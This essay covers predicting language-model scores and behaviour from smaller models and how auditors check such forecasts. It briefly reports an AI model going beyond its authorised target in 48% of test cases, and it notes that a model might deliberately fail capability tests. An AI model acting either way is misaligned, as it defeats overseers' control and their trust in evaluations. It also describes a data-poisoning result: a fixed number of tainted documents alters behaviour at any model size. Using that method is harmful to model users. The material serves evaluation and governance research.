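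A different formula may fit the same runs and extrapolate better. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann's formula with a new one on a public set of training runs. When fitted to the full selection of runs, the two had similar errors on the most distant runs, 2.46 for Hoffmann's formula and 2.32 for the new one. When fitted to a more limited selection, their errors were 9.82 and 1.57. The choice of formula therefore matters a lot when a developer has only a few runs.

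Mathematicians can derive power laws for simplified models of learning. Suppose that predicting text requires many separate facts, and that the k-th most common fact appears with probability proportional to k^−(1+α). If a model with N parameters learns only the N most common facts, and each missing fact adds the same loss whenever it appears, the extra loss is proportional to the sum of k^−(1+α) over all k above N. That sum is approximately N^−α/α, which has the same form as the second term of the formula.

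Nobody has shown that real text divides into facts with these frequencies, or that a transformer learns them in this order during training. A proof for real models would need a mathematical description of the text and a guarantee about what training produces, and researchers have neither. Even in the simplified model, the power law holds only as far as the frequencies follow the pattern. If the frequencies fell more slowly after the billionth fact, models with more than a billion parameters would have a higher loss than the formula predicts. The losses of smaller models would all include the same extra amount, so a developer would mistake it for part of the floor.

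## From small models to larger ones: predicting task scores and behaviour

Developers can't tell what a larger model will be able to do from a forecast of its training loss, even an accurate one. Test scores measure ability more directly, but they are harder to predict because each answer is graded right or wrong, so a small difference in probability can change the grade.

Suppose each answer on a test is 20 tokens long, and the grader accepts it only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others, its score is that probability to the power of 20.

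| Accuracy per token | Score |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004% |
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

As accuracy per token rises from 80% to 95%, the score rises from about 1% to 36%. On a test of 100 questions, models with 60% and 70% accuracy per token would probably both score zero, and a model with 80% would score zero about 31% of the time. If all three scored zero, their scores would show no trend to extrapolate.

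### Emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models below a certain size do no better than chance, while larger ones do much better. They called the ability to do such tasks emergent and thought it could not be predicted from the results of smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that such jumps can come from the choice of metric and from tests with too few questions. In the 20-token example, the model improves steadily, and only the grading makes the improvement look sudden. A tester could see the progress by counting correct tokens or by using enough questions. At 70% accuracy per token, it takes about 3,750 questions to have a 95% chance of at least one fully correct answer.

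Defenders of emergence can reply that the score is often what matters. A 20-token command with one wrong token may be useless, so usefulness rises suddenly even if accuracy per token doesn't. Lourie, Hu and Cho report in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) that changing the metric removes some jumps, but that other improvements remain "stubbornly emergent". Zhengxiao Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that scores become predictable only once training loss falls below a threshold.

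The objection about metrics seems right for tasks like the 20-token one, but a developer who wants to forecast the score still has to predict the smoother quantity, accuracy per token, very precisely. Predicting 93% accuracy per token instead of 95% lowers the forecast score from 36% to 23%.

### Probability on the wrong options

Multiple-choice tests have short answers, so the power of 20 can't explain why their scores are hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found a different cause by following the calculation of a score:

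1. Take the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write next.
2. Divide it by the total probability of the listed options.
3. Mark the question as correct if the right option has the largest share.

For each question, they measured how closely the result of each step followed training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the first probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the second step, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and the third step lowered the correlations further.

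The later steps also depend on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. A model that gives the right option 40% gets the question right if three wrong options have 20% each, but gets it wrong if one of them has the remaining 60%. A larger model can therefore score lower on a question than a smaller one despite giving the right option a higher probability. For example, a small model might give the right option 10% and each wrong option 5%, with the rest on text that isn't an option, and get the question right. A larger model that gives the right option 30% but one wrong option 35% has a lower loss on the right option and gets the question wrong.

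Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel these effects, because a shift between two wrong options matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the right one. The Brier score, which uses the probabilities instead of just the top choice, didn't solve the problem either, because a forecaster would still have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that right and wrong options tend to gain probability together as compute grows, but for any given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several powers of ten.

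### Predicting the loss first

A common approach is to forecast something smoother than the score and then convert it. It works like this:

1. Train a ladder of small models, and record each one's score on the task and its loss on the right answers.
2. Fit a curve that predicts this loss from training compute.
3. Fit a second curve that predicts the score from the loss L. It is usually S-shaped, such as score = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀))), where b is the lowest score, a + b the highest, L₀ the midpoint and k the steepness.
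4. Read the large model's loss off the first curve and convert it to a score with the second.

Meta used this approach for Llama 3. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) used it to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model from much smaller models. On MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), TriviaQA and two other tasks, the predictions were off by about 2 to 3% of the true score.

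The second curve can magnify errors from the first. With b = 0, a = 1, k = 10 and L₀ = 1, forecasting a loss of 0.98 instead of 1.00 changes the predicted score from 50% to 55%. The same error at a loss of 1.30 changes the score by only one percentage point. Forecasts are therefore least reliable where the score rises fastest, which is often where developers most want them.

### Predicting the score directly

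Researchers at Apple left out the intermediate loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted a power law to the logarithm of the score Q:

−log Q = A/C^α

C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each task. Scores on multiple-choice tasks are first rescaled so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. With four options, a score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

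Suppose a model scores 10% on a task and another with ten times the compute scores 25%. If Q is the score, the tenfold increase multiplies −log Q by 0.6, from 2.30 to 1.39. If the next two tenfold increases do the same, the score should rise to 43% and then 61%.

The 20-token example suggests why this formula might hold. If the average loss per token of the answer is L, the chance of getting the whole answer right is e^(−20L), so −log Q = 20L. If L falls towards zero as a power of compute, so does −log Q. But a benchmark averages over questions of different lengths and difficulties, and the average needn't follow the same law. Krajewski and colleagues present the formula as an empirical fit and don't offer a theory to explain it.

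They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. For the main test they kept 20 tokens per parameter, fitted the law on budgets up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times that much compute. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points over 12 benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. They also compared the law with other methods, using their own versions of the two-stage approach.

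| Method | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Direct power law | 1.5 |
| Direct law with one change of slope | 2.0 |
| Two stages, straight line from loss to score | 4.4 |
| Two stages, S-shaped curve from loss to score | 4.7 |

(The 1.5 comes from this comparison, and the 2.0 for the same law from the separate test on all 12 benchmarks.)

On the harder half of the ARC questions, the S-shaped two-stage curve fitted the small models' scores better than the direct law with a change of slope did, but it predicted the larger models' scores worse. A close fit to small models' scores is therefore a poor way to choose between methods.

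A second version of the law replaces the single term with two, one for parameters and one for tokens, as in the formula for training loss but without a floor. Its average error was 1.8 points on runs with more compute or more text per parameter than the runs used to fit it.

The direct law did well in these tests, but the extrapolation was short. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted the law only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too erratic, so it can't help a developer whose small models all score near zero. OpenAI extrapolated much further for GPT-4 in 2023, predicting the average log pass rate on a set of coding problems from models trained with about a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also reported that results on individual problems sometimes got worse as models grew, even though the average was smooth.

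### Hints for models that score zero

If small models can't solve any of the problems, a tester can make the problems easier by a controlled amount. This is the idea behind a method that van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, developed:

1. Show the model part of a worked solution to each problem, either its opening or the whole text with randomly chosen words hidden. The hint level H is the share shown.
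2. Measure each small model's score at several hint levels.
3. Fit a single S-shaped curve to all the scores, in which the score depends on β₁C + β₂H + β₃. Here C is the logarithm of compute.
4. Set H to zero and C to the large model's value.

Suppose the fit shows that seeing half the solution raises a model's score as much as a thousandfold increase in compute. If a small model scores 20% with half the solution, a model with a thousand times its compute should score 20% with no help.

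One test of the method used Delphi, a series of models trained with the same recipe at increasing scale. The largest scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A hinted law fitted to models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute predicted this score to within three points, while an ordinary law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. An ordinary law fitted to only the three smallest models was too high, which suggests that scores near zero hardly constrain the curve. This test used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token.

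Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median prediction error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. The main comparison excludes cases where every model scored above zero, so ordinary scaling laws would probably do better on easier tests. The method also assumes the exchange rate between hints and compute stays the same down to no hint. This assumption fit the measured scores better for some combinations of models and hints than for others.

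### Forecasts from other people's models

A developer who hasn't trained a series of smaller models can look for patterns in published results. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, collected 56,143 results for 51 models on BIG-bench, a large set of tasks contributed by researchers. They trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model's family and size, the task and the number of solved examples in the prompt. The network explained more than 95% of the variation in randomly withheld results.

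That was an easy test, because the network could often fill a gap between two known scores. For instance, if the training data included a model's scores with one and three solved examples, the network only had to estimate the score with two. When the researchers withheld whole model families on whole groups of tasks, the share of variation in scores that the network explained fell to 86%. Predicting scores for a larger model remained difficult when they withheld the largest GPT-3 model or the largest PaLM model. It was much easier to predict scores when a model was given more solved examples, and there the network explained over 90% of the variation. In another of the harder tests, the network often overestimated scores and predicted sudden improvements that didn't happen.

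In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score attainable with a given amount of compute, rather than the score a typical model gets. They fitted an S-shaped curve to models from one period to estimate the score that 98% of public models fall below at each amount of compute, then checked it against models released in the next period. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of 98%.

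A curve that is far too high would also pass that check, since all models would fall below it. But a second measure, which accounts for distance from the curve, was stable on the same four benchmarks. On difficult mathematics problems, more new models than expected scored above the curve, so a forecast from older models would have been too low. All these tests compared newer models with older ones in the same range of compute, so they don't show that the curve holds for larger models.

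A third approach learns the shape of the curve from many training runs. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a forecaster on 144 runs of models with 90 million to one billion parameters. For a new run, the forecaster takes the scores from the first fifth of training and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text, and predicts a range for the score at any later point.

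On 66 tasks, the forecaster's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve that predicts score from loss. The curve had the advantage of knowing the true later loss, but it did not receive the run's early scores. A version of the forecaster that used only those early scores, without the token probabilities, achieved about 90% of the improvement over the curve. The forecaster's 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time.

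The forecaster also worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters, much larger than those it had learned from. But it needed data from the first fifth of each model's training, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one.

### Tasks with high signal and low noise

Developers often don't need the exact score. They may only want to know which of two datasets will produce the better large model, so they train a small model on each and compare. Heineman and colleagues looked for a way to tell which benchmarks are suitable for this. They define two quantities:

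- **Signal** is the gap between the best and worst scores among models of similar size, divided by the average score.
- **Noise** is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few saved versions in training, divided by their average.

Suppose models trained on different datasets score between 40% and 44% on one benchmark, and each model's score typically varies by 0.2 points near the end of training. The ratio of signal to noise is about 4/0.2 = 20. On another benchmark the models score between 30% and 40%, but each score varies by 2 points, so the ratio is 10/2 = 5. The first benchmark is more useful for choosing a dataset, even though its scores are closer together.

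They tested this on 25 datasets, using models with 60 to 750 million parameters to predict the ranking of models with about a billion. The signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of model pairs ranked correctly. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted that share well. When they forecast the 13-billion-parameter model's scores, the forecast error had a correlation of 0.65 with the noise in that model's own results.

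Noise also limits how precise a forecast can be. On ARC Challenge, the scores of a model with one billion parameters varied by 1.7 points across its last 30 saved versions, so a forecast within half a point of the final score would have been partly luck. Averaging scores over several saved versions reduces the noise, and Heineman and colleagues also recommend dropping noisy parts of a benchmark and using the model's probabilities instead of its accuracy. These changes make forecasts more reliable, but a developer who keeps only predictable tasks learns nothing about the others.

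### How many tasks scale predictably

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks on which Samir Gadre and colleagues had tested models in 2024, and classified the curves of score against loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped suddenly, got worse as loss fell, were very noisy or showed no trend.

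Extrapolation is especially unreliable when scores change direction as models grow. Suppose a four-option question has a wrong answer that appears in many texts. The smallest models guess and are right 25% of the time. Medium-sized models have learned the common mistake and are right 10% of the time, while the largest are right 70% of the time. A curve fitted to only the small and medium models would predict a further decline. Researchers call a decline with size inverse scaling, and a decline followed by a recovery U-shaped scaling.

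Results on the same task can also differ between experiments. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in Gadre's experiments but improved smoothly in another group's, which used different models and more answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

These findings look hard to reconcile with Apple's, but the two studies differ in almost every respect that matters:

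| | Lourie and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 46, including many unusual ones | 12 popular benchmarks |
| Models | Other groups' models, trained on several datasets | One recipe, mainly one mix of data |
| Low scores | Included | Dropped if under five points above chance |
| Success means | A close fit to a straight line | Small errors on larger models |

The last difference may matter most, because Lourie and colleagues count a sudden jump as irregular, while Apple's formula can produce an S-shaped rise. A task could therefore fail their test and still be predictable with Apple's formula. A task could also pass their test and not be predictable with the formula, because they judged the fit and did not forecast the scores of withheld models.

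Apple's results also depended on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, a collection of web pages, performance on code and mathematics stayed at chance. Scores rose more than ten points above chance on eight of the 12 benchmarks, and the researchers fitted the law only to those.

The 39% is a good reason not to assume that a new task will scale smoothly, but it isn't an estimate for tasks in general, because the 46 tasks weren't a random sample. Apple's result is the better guide for a developer who keeps the recipe fixed, has small models that already score well above chance and wants to predict the scores of a model a few times larger.

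### When equal loss means equal ability

Several groups have found that models with the same training loss tend to get the same scores, even if one has more parameters and the other was trained on more text. If that were always true, a developer could forecast a large model's scores from its loss alone.

The rule works best for models trained on the same data. Suppose two models both have an average loss of 2.0 on a validation set that is half code and half prose. One has a loss of 1.5 on code and 2.5 on prose, and the other has the reverse. The first is probably better at programming. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in task performance.

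The text used to measure loss can also reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation. At a given loss, the RedPajama models scored higher when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models scored higher when it was measured on computer code.

In forecasting experiments, Hu and colleagues used S-shaped curves to predict a model's score from its loss. The curves had about four times as much error on new model families as on repeat runs of familiar models, even though the researchers had supplied the correct loss.

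Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, can change scores a lot, depending on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that base models were already close to the best attainable scores on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge, but far below them on difficult mathematics and following instructions. A forecast for base models may therefore be nearly right for an assistant's knowledge scores but much too low for its mathematics scores.

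A model can also score higher without more training if it gets several attempts at each problem. The gain depends on how its success rate varies between problems, as with repeated runs of METR's tasks. A model that scores 20% with one attempt could score anywhere from 20% to 89% with ten.

Krajewski and colleagues extended their law to repeated attempts on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They made log(−log Q) depend on the logarithm of compute, the logarithm of the number of attempts and the product of the two. The product term allows extra attempts to help larger models more. The average error was 2.8 points on cases with more compute or more attempts than the fit used. These scores count a problem as solved if any attempt passes, so they apply in practice only when the user can recognise a correct answer.

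### Behaviour that affects safety

Researchers have measured few trends in safety-relevant behaviour as carefully as trends in test scores, and the trends they have found go in different directions. In 2021, Stephanie Lin and colleagues tested models on questions that people often answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions, and found that larger models were generally less truthful. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's own opinions back to them.

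Deep Ganguli and colleagues, also in 2022, had people try to provoke harmful answers from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Models trained with human feedback became harder to provoke as they grew, but the other kinds of model showed no clear trend. Because the effect of size depended on the training, a forecast from one kind of model would have been wrong for another. All these experiments used models that are now old, and three sizes are too few to establish the shape of a trend.

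Extrapolations sometimes fail because people assume the wrong quantity will stay constant. For example, someone who slips tainted documents into a model's training data may be able to change its behaviour. Researchers had usually described the amount needed as a share of the data. If that share stayed constant, a model trained on 20 times as much text would need 20 times as many tainted documents, and larger models would be harder to alter.

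In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues tested this by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones more text. The number of tainted documents needed was roughly the same at every size, so with 20 times as much text, the share needed fell to about a twentieth. Anyone who had assumed a constant share would have greatly overestimated how well size protects a model. The experiments covered only simple changes in behaviour. The number may not stay constant for more complicated changes, or for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

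## Checking an extrapolation before relying on it

The assumption that attackers need a fixed share of a model's training data seemed reasonable until researchers tested it. Regulators, customers and safety reviewers who have to accept or reject a developer's inference can rarely run experiments of that size, but they can find out what the developer is assuming and whether anyone has tested it.

These checks work best in the order given, because a reviewer who doesn't know the premise can't tell which evidence bears on it.

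1. Name the premise. The developer should be able to complete the sentence "the untested cases will resemble the tested ones because..." with something specific, such as a random draw, a proof or a fitted curve. "The model did well on many tests" is not a premise.
2. Ask over what range the premise has held, and measure that range and the new one in the same units. Forecasts of rare failures, for example, have a track record over about two factors of ten, not six.
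3. Backtest over a gap as wide as the one to be crossed. A developer who wants to predict a model with 100 times the compute should first predict the largest existing model from those with at most a hundredth of its compute. If too few models remain to fit a curve, the method has no track record at that distance.
4. Compare the method with a trivial forecast, such as "the same score as the last model" or "the same gain as last time". For models stronger than any before them, a plain average over random items predicted benchmark scores better than almost every elaborate method.
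5. Fit a rival curve that matches the data about as well, and report both forecasts. Well-fitting curves disagreed by a factor of at least 14 in all four of the scaling ladders that Mlodozeniec and Frei examined.
6. Fix in advance the result that would refute the forecast, including the test, the set-up and the score. Otherwise the developer can explain away almost any result.

For claims about dangerous abilities, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list premises that developers often leave unstated. A developer who says that an existing model is safe because it failed some tests is assuming that:

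- the evaluators have considered every route to serious harm;
- a model that fails the test tasks can't do the dangerous tasks they stand for;
- the evaluators brought out the model's full ability.

Claims about future models require more assumptions. Developers usually look for precursors, which are milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. They assume that a dangerous ability can't appear without its precursor, and that the two are far enough apart in compute for a test to fall between them. They also assume that they are tracking everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms, and that their forecasts are accurate.

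Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify such a list of assumptions, with outside experts reviewing it. For high-risk systems, they would halt development unless the assumptions very probably hold. They think nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions for AI systems that act on their own, so the rule would stop a lot of development. A regulator could require the list without halting development, and refuse to count any test result that depends on an assumption the developer can't justify.

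### Claims that a model can't do something

A success shows that a model has an ability, provided it didn't copy a leaked answer. A model that fails may still have the ability, because a different prompt, set of tools or budget might bring it out. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from computer security. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common kind of memory error. When another team put different software around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

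A more recent case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 for two harnesses, which are the software that passes inputs to a model and carries out its actions. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

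| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at the maximum setting and about 80 at the low one. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every setting, so lower spending doesn't explain the Standard harness's lower scores. With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. A tester who had tried only the low setting with that harness would have reported 17.5% for a model that can score 98%.

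Both sets of scores are useful. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers on equal terms, and 62.7% is the right figure for that, but not for estimating what a customer or an attacker could get from Astra with better software. It is also a mistake to compare one model's score from one harness with another model's score from a different harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness.

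OpenAI had tried similar changes on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history instead raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

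The results don't support measuring such a gain once and applying it to later scores as a fixed correction. If Astra had gained the same 25 points, it would have scored 88% at maximum effort, and the same multiple would have given an impossible 180%. It actually scored 98.6%. The two comparisons used different games, so they aren't a clean test.

Claims that a model *won't* do something have a similar weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra in 0%. By the rule of three, even 300 cases without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1%, and that limit would apply only to situations like those in the test.

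### Can tests set an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a failed test can't show that a model lacks a capability. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best way to use the model, and later fine-tuning or better tools may turn failures into successes. A model that narrowly fails each part of a dangerous job might learn what it is missing from material in its prompt. The model might also recognise the test and fail on purpose. Training it on worked examples could counter deliberate failure for known kinds of attack, but not for undiscovered ones, because evaluators have no examples of them.

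They make an exception for misuse by people, where evaluators only need to get more out of the model than any attacker could, rather than find its limit. Evaluators have advantages over attackers, such as access to versions without safety training and the ability to fine-tune. Those advantages shrink if somebody steals the model's weights, and they may not be enough against a well-funded state. The comparison with human attackers doesn't help when an AI system acts on its own, because the system may use abilities that no evaluator managed to elicit.

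Developers who base safety arguments on tests try hard to draw out a model's capabilities, then add a safety margin. For example, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since replaced, researchers could show that a model was below a danger threshold only by trying and failing to get useful results from it with the resources of a realistic attacker. They had to test versions without safety training and consider fine-tuning, expert prompting and added software. The policy also called for a margin in case somebody stole or modified the model in the following months. If the researchers couldn't show that the model was below the threshold, Anthropic would treat it as if it had crossed it.

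That last rule is the best part of the reply because it prevents a weak test from clearing a model. The margin is harder to defend. If the danger level had been exploiting 50% of the memory errors, GPT-4 Turbo's 5% would have seemed to leave a comfortable margin of 45 points. New software would have raised the score to 71%, 21 points above the danger level. In its policy, Anthropic itself called the effect of later improvements very difficult to estimate.

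A developer can backtest the margin by rerunning last year's models with this year's tools and measuring how much the scores rise. If they rise by more than the margin, the margin is too small. If they hardly rise, a claim that attackers with similar tools can't get a model to do a task is more credible, though the backtest doesn't cover a model that fails on purpose.

Sometimes a developer declines to claim that its model lacks a capability. In August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its safety policy. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company then began rewriting that policy. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had also paused some training for two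 weeks and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. Test results can support the claim that a capability level cannot be ruled out, and OpenAI could act on that claim without knowing exactly what Astra could do.

### What the rules assume

Developers can't run every test on every version of a model, so their policies specify when an old result still counts. Anthropic's 2025 policy required full testing when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one to go through it. Either of two changes was enough:

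- a fourfold increase in effective compute, which expresses an improvement in performance as the extra training compute that would have produced it;
- six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods.

Below both limits, no further testing was necessary unless the officer in charge of the policy asked for it. A series of small increases couldn't escape testing, because the policy compared each model with the last fully tested one. The factor of four is based on the premise that no dangerous ability goes from safely absent to present within one such increase. That is plausible if scores rise smoothly. Under the previous section's example power law, a fourfold increase in compute would raise a score of 10% to about 18%. But some abilities rise much faster than that, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that a dangerous ability might appear at the same time as its precursor.

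The six-month limit has a weaker basis. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no measure of how much new elicitation methods improve a model. The premise is that six months of new methods improve a model by less than the headroom, but on ARC-AGI-3, changing two settings nearly tripled a score.

The 2025 policy allowed Anthropic to rule out the automation of its own researchers' work if a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. This premise is easier to accept because such tasks are part of the job, so a model that can't do them can't do the whole job. The remaining doubt is whether a model that failed the tasks could have done them with better elicitation.

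Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, commits the company to a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

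Under these provisions, Anthropic uses its judgement to decide when to start a new analysis, rather than the factor of four it used in 2025. This means it can respond to a jump in one dangerous ability that an overall measure would miss. However, outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic should have started a new analysis, and the rule depends on the company noticing a significant change before it has done the full analysis.

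The 2026 policy also bases a threshold on a trend. One sign that AI has dramatically accelerated AI research is two years' worth of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, normal progress is a ninefold gain in effective compute per year, so two years' worth would be an 81-fold gain. The baseline includes the fastest progress over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Using this baseline assumes that the old rate is still a fair estimate of what people would achieve alone.

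The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lets companies that sign it rely partly on results from another model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must have independent outside evaluators test their models unless they can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or they can't appoint a qualified evaluator. Comparable benchmark performance is part of the case for similarity. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that companies need not publish summaries of their safety documents for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". Anthropic's 2026 policy includes a looser version of this idea, under which the company expects to analyse similar models together if it can justify the grouping.

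Similar scores alone are poor support for the premise that two models carry similar risks, because models with the same score can differ widely in how often they fail dangerously. A reviewer should therefore ask for a comparison on the dangerous tasks, with equally strong elicitation for both models, and ask what changed in training.

### Testing the forecasters

All these rules depend on the developer's understanding of its own models, which a regulator could test directly. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes what he calls prediction evaluations. In his main example, the procedure works like this:

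1. The developer submits a model and the results of its own tests.
2. The regulator builds new tests of the same kind of task, with a wider variety of inputs.
3. The developer receives a detailed description of the new tests but works under supervision, so that it can't run them.
4. For each new test, the developer predicts whether the model will succeed.
5. Someone runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions.

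If the developer does little better than chance, the regulator could demand more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release.

Whether predictions beat chance depends on how chance is defined. If a model succeeds on 20 of 100 new tests, someone who knows only that the model is generally weak could predict failure every time and be right on 80. Chan suggests a better standard, which is to compare the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts such as the model's size and training compute. Suppose the group gets 80 predictions right and the developer gets 86, with the developer alone right on ten tests and the group alone right on four. A gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 18% of the time even if both were equally accurate, so 100 tests would be too few to show that the developer knows more.

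The direction of the errors matters too, because underestimating a dangerous ability is usually worse than overestimating it. But if the regulator penalises only underestimates, developers will learn to overestimate. Chan suggests also grading the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate.

One objection to prediction evaluations is that a developer who doubts its tests could run more of them instead of predicting results. Another is that forecasters might all be so bad that testing each one is pointless. Running more tests is better when the cases in question can be tested now. Prediction evaluations are more useful for larger models and situations that nobody can test yet. Even then, a good result supports the developer's judgement only over gaps similar to the one between the old tests and the new ones.

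### An invented audit

A developer has trained five models with the same recipe and run each on the same 400 hacking tasks, with one attempt per task and a simple harness.

| Training compute (units) | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2% |
| 4 | 16 | 4% |
| 16 | 28 | 7% |
| 64 | 48 | 12% |
| 256 | 80 | 20% |

Its policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that can solve 40% of such tasks. It now plans a model with 4,096 units, 16 times the compute of the largest so far. It fits Krajewski and colleagues' power law to the five scores, forecasts 34%, and claims the present safeguards will be enough. An auditor has to decide whether to accept that claim.

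The auditor writes down two premises, that the power law will continue to hold and that the simple harness gets as much out of the model as an attacker could. The law has fitted models from 1 to 256 units, and the claim extends it by another factor of 16.

To backtest the law over the same distance, the auditor fits it to the three smallest models and predicts the largest model's score. The fit predicts 16.4%, but the model scored 20%. The 3.6-point error could be chance, but it is in the unsafe direction and is more than half of the six-point gap between the forecast and the threshold.

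Two trivial forecasts from the same three models assume that the last step's change repeats with each fourfold increase. Adding the same number of points each time gives 13%, which is worse than the power law's forecast, and multiplying by the same factor each time gives 21%, which is better. One comparison can't settle which method is best, but it gives little reason to trust the power law.

The auditor then fits an S-shaped curve in which every fourfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. This curve matches all five scores to within half a point, and the power law matches them to within about one point. The standard error of the largest model's score is two points, so the data can't distinguish the two curves. The S-shaped curve predicts a score of 47% for the new model, which is above the threshold.

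A model with 1,024 units would help to decide between them, because the power law predicts 26% there and the rival 32%. The developer agrees beforehand that 120 or more solved tasks would refute its law. If the law is right, that has about a 5% chance of happening. If the rival is right, it has about an 83% chance. (Both figures ignore the uncertainty in the fitted curves.)

Finally, the auditor tests the second premise by giving the 256-unit model a better harness and several attempts at each task. The model solves 140 of the 400, or 35%, with a 95% interval from about 30% to 40%, so the existing model is already close to the threshold. The last sixteenfold increase in compute added 13 points with the simple harness, and a gain half that size would take the new model past 40%.

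The auditor rejects the claim. The results support a narrower one, that the 256-unit model solves about 20% of tasks like these with one attempt and the simple harness. The developer can put the stronger safeguards in place before the full run, or stop at 1,024 units and test again with the better harness. If the 1,024-unit model solves fewer than 120 tasks with the simple harness, the auditor can keep the power law but would still reject the original claim, because the law predicts only performance with the simple harness.
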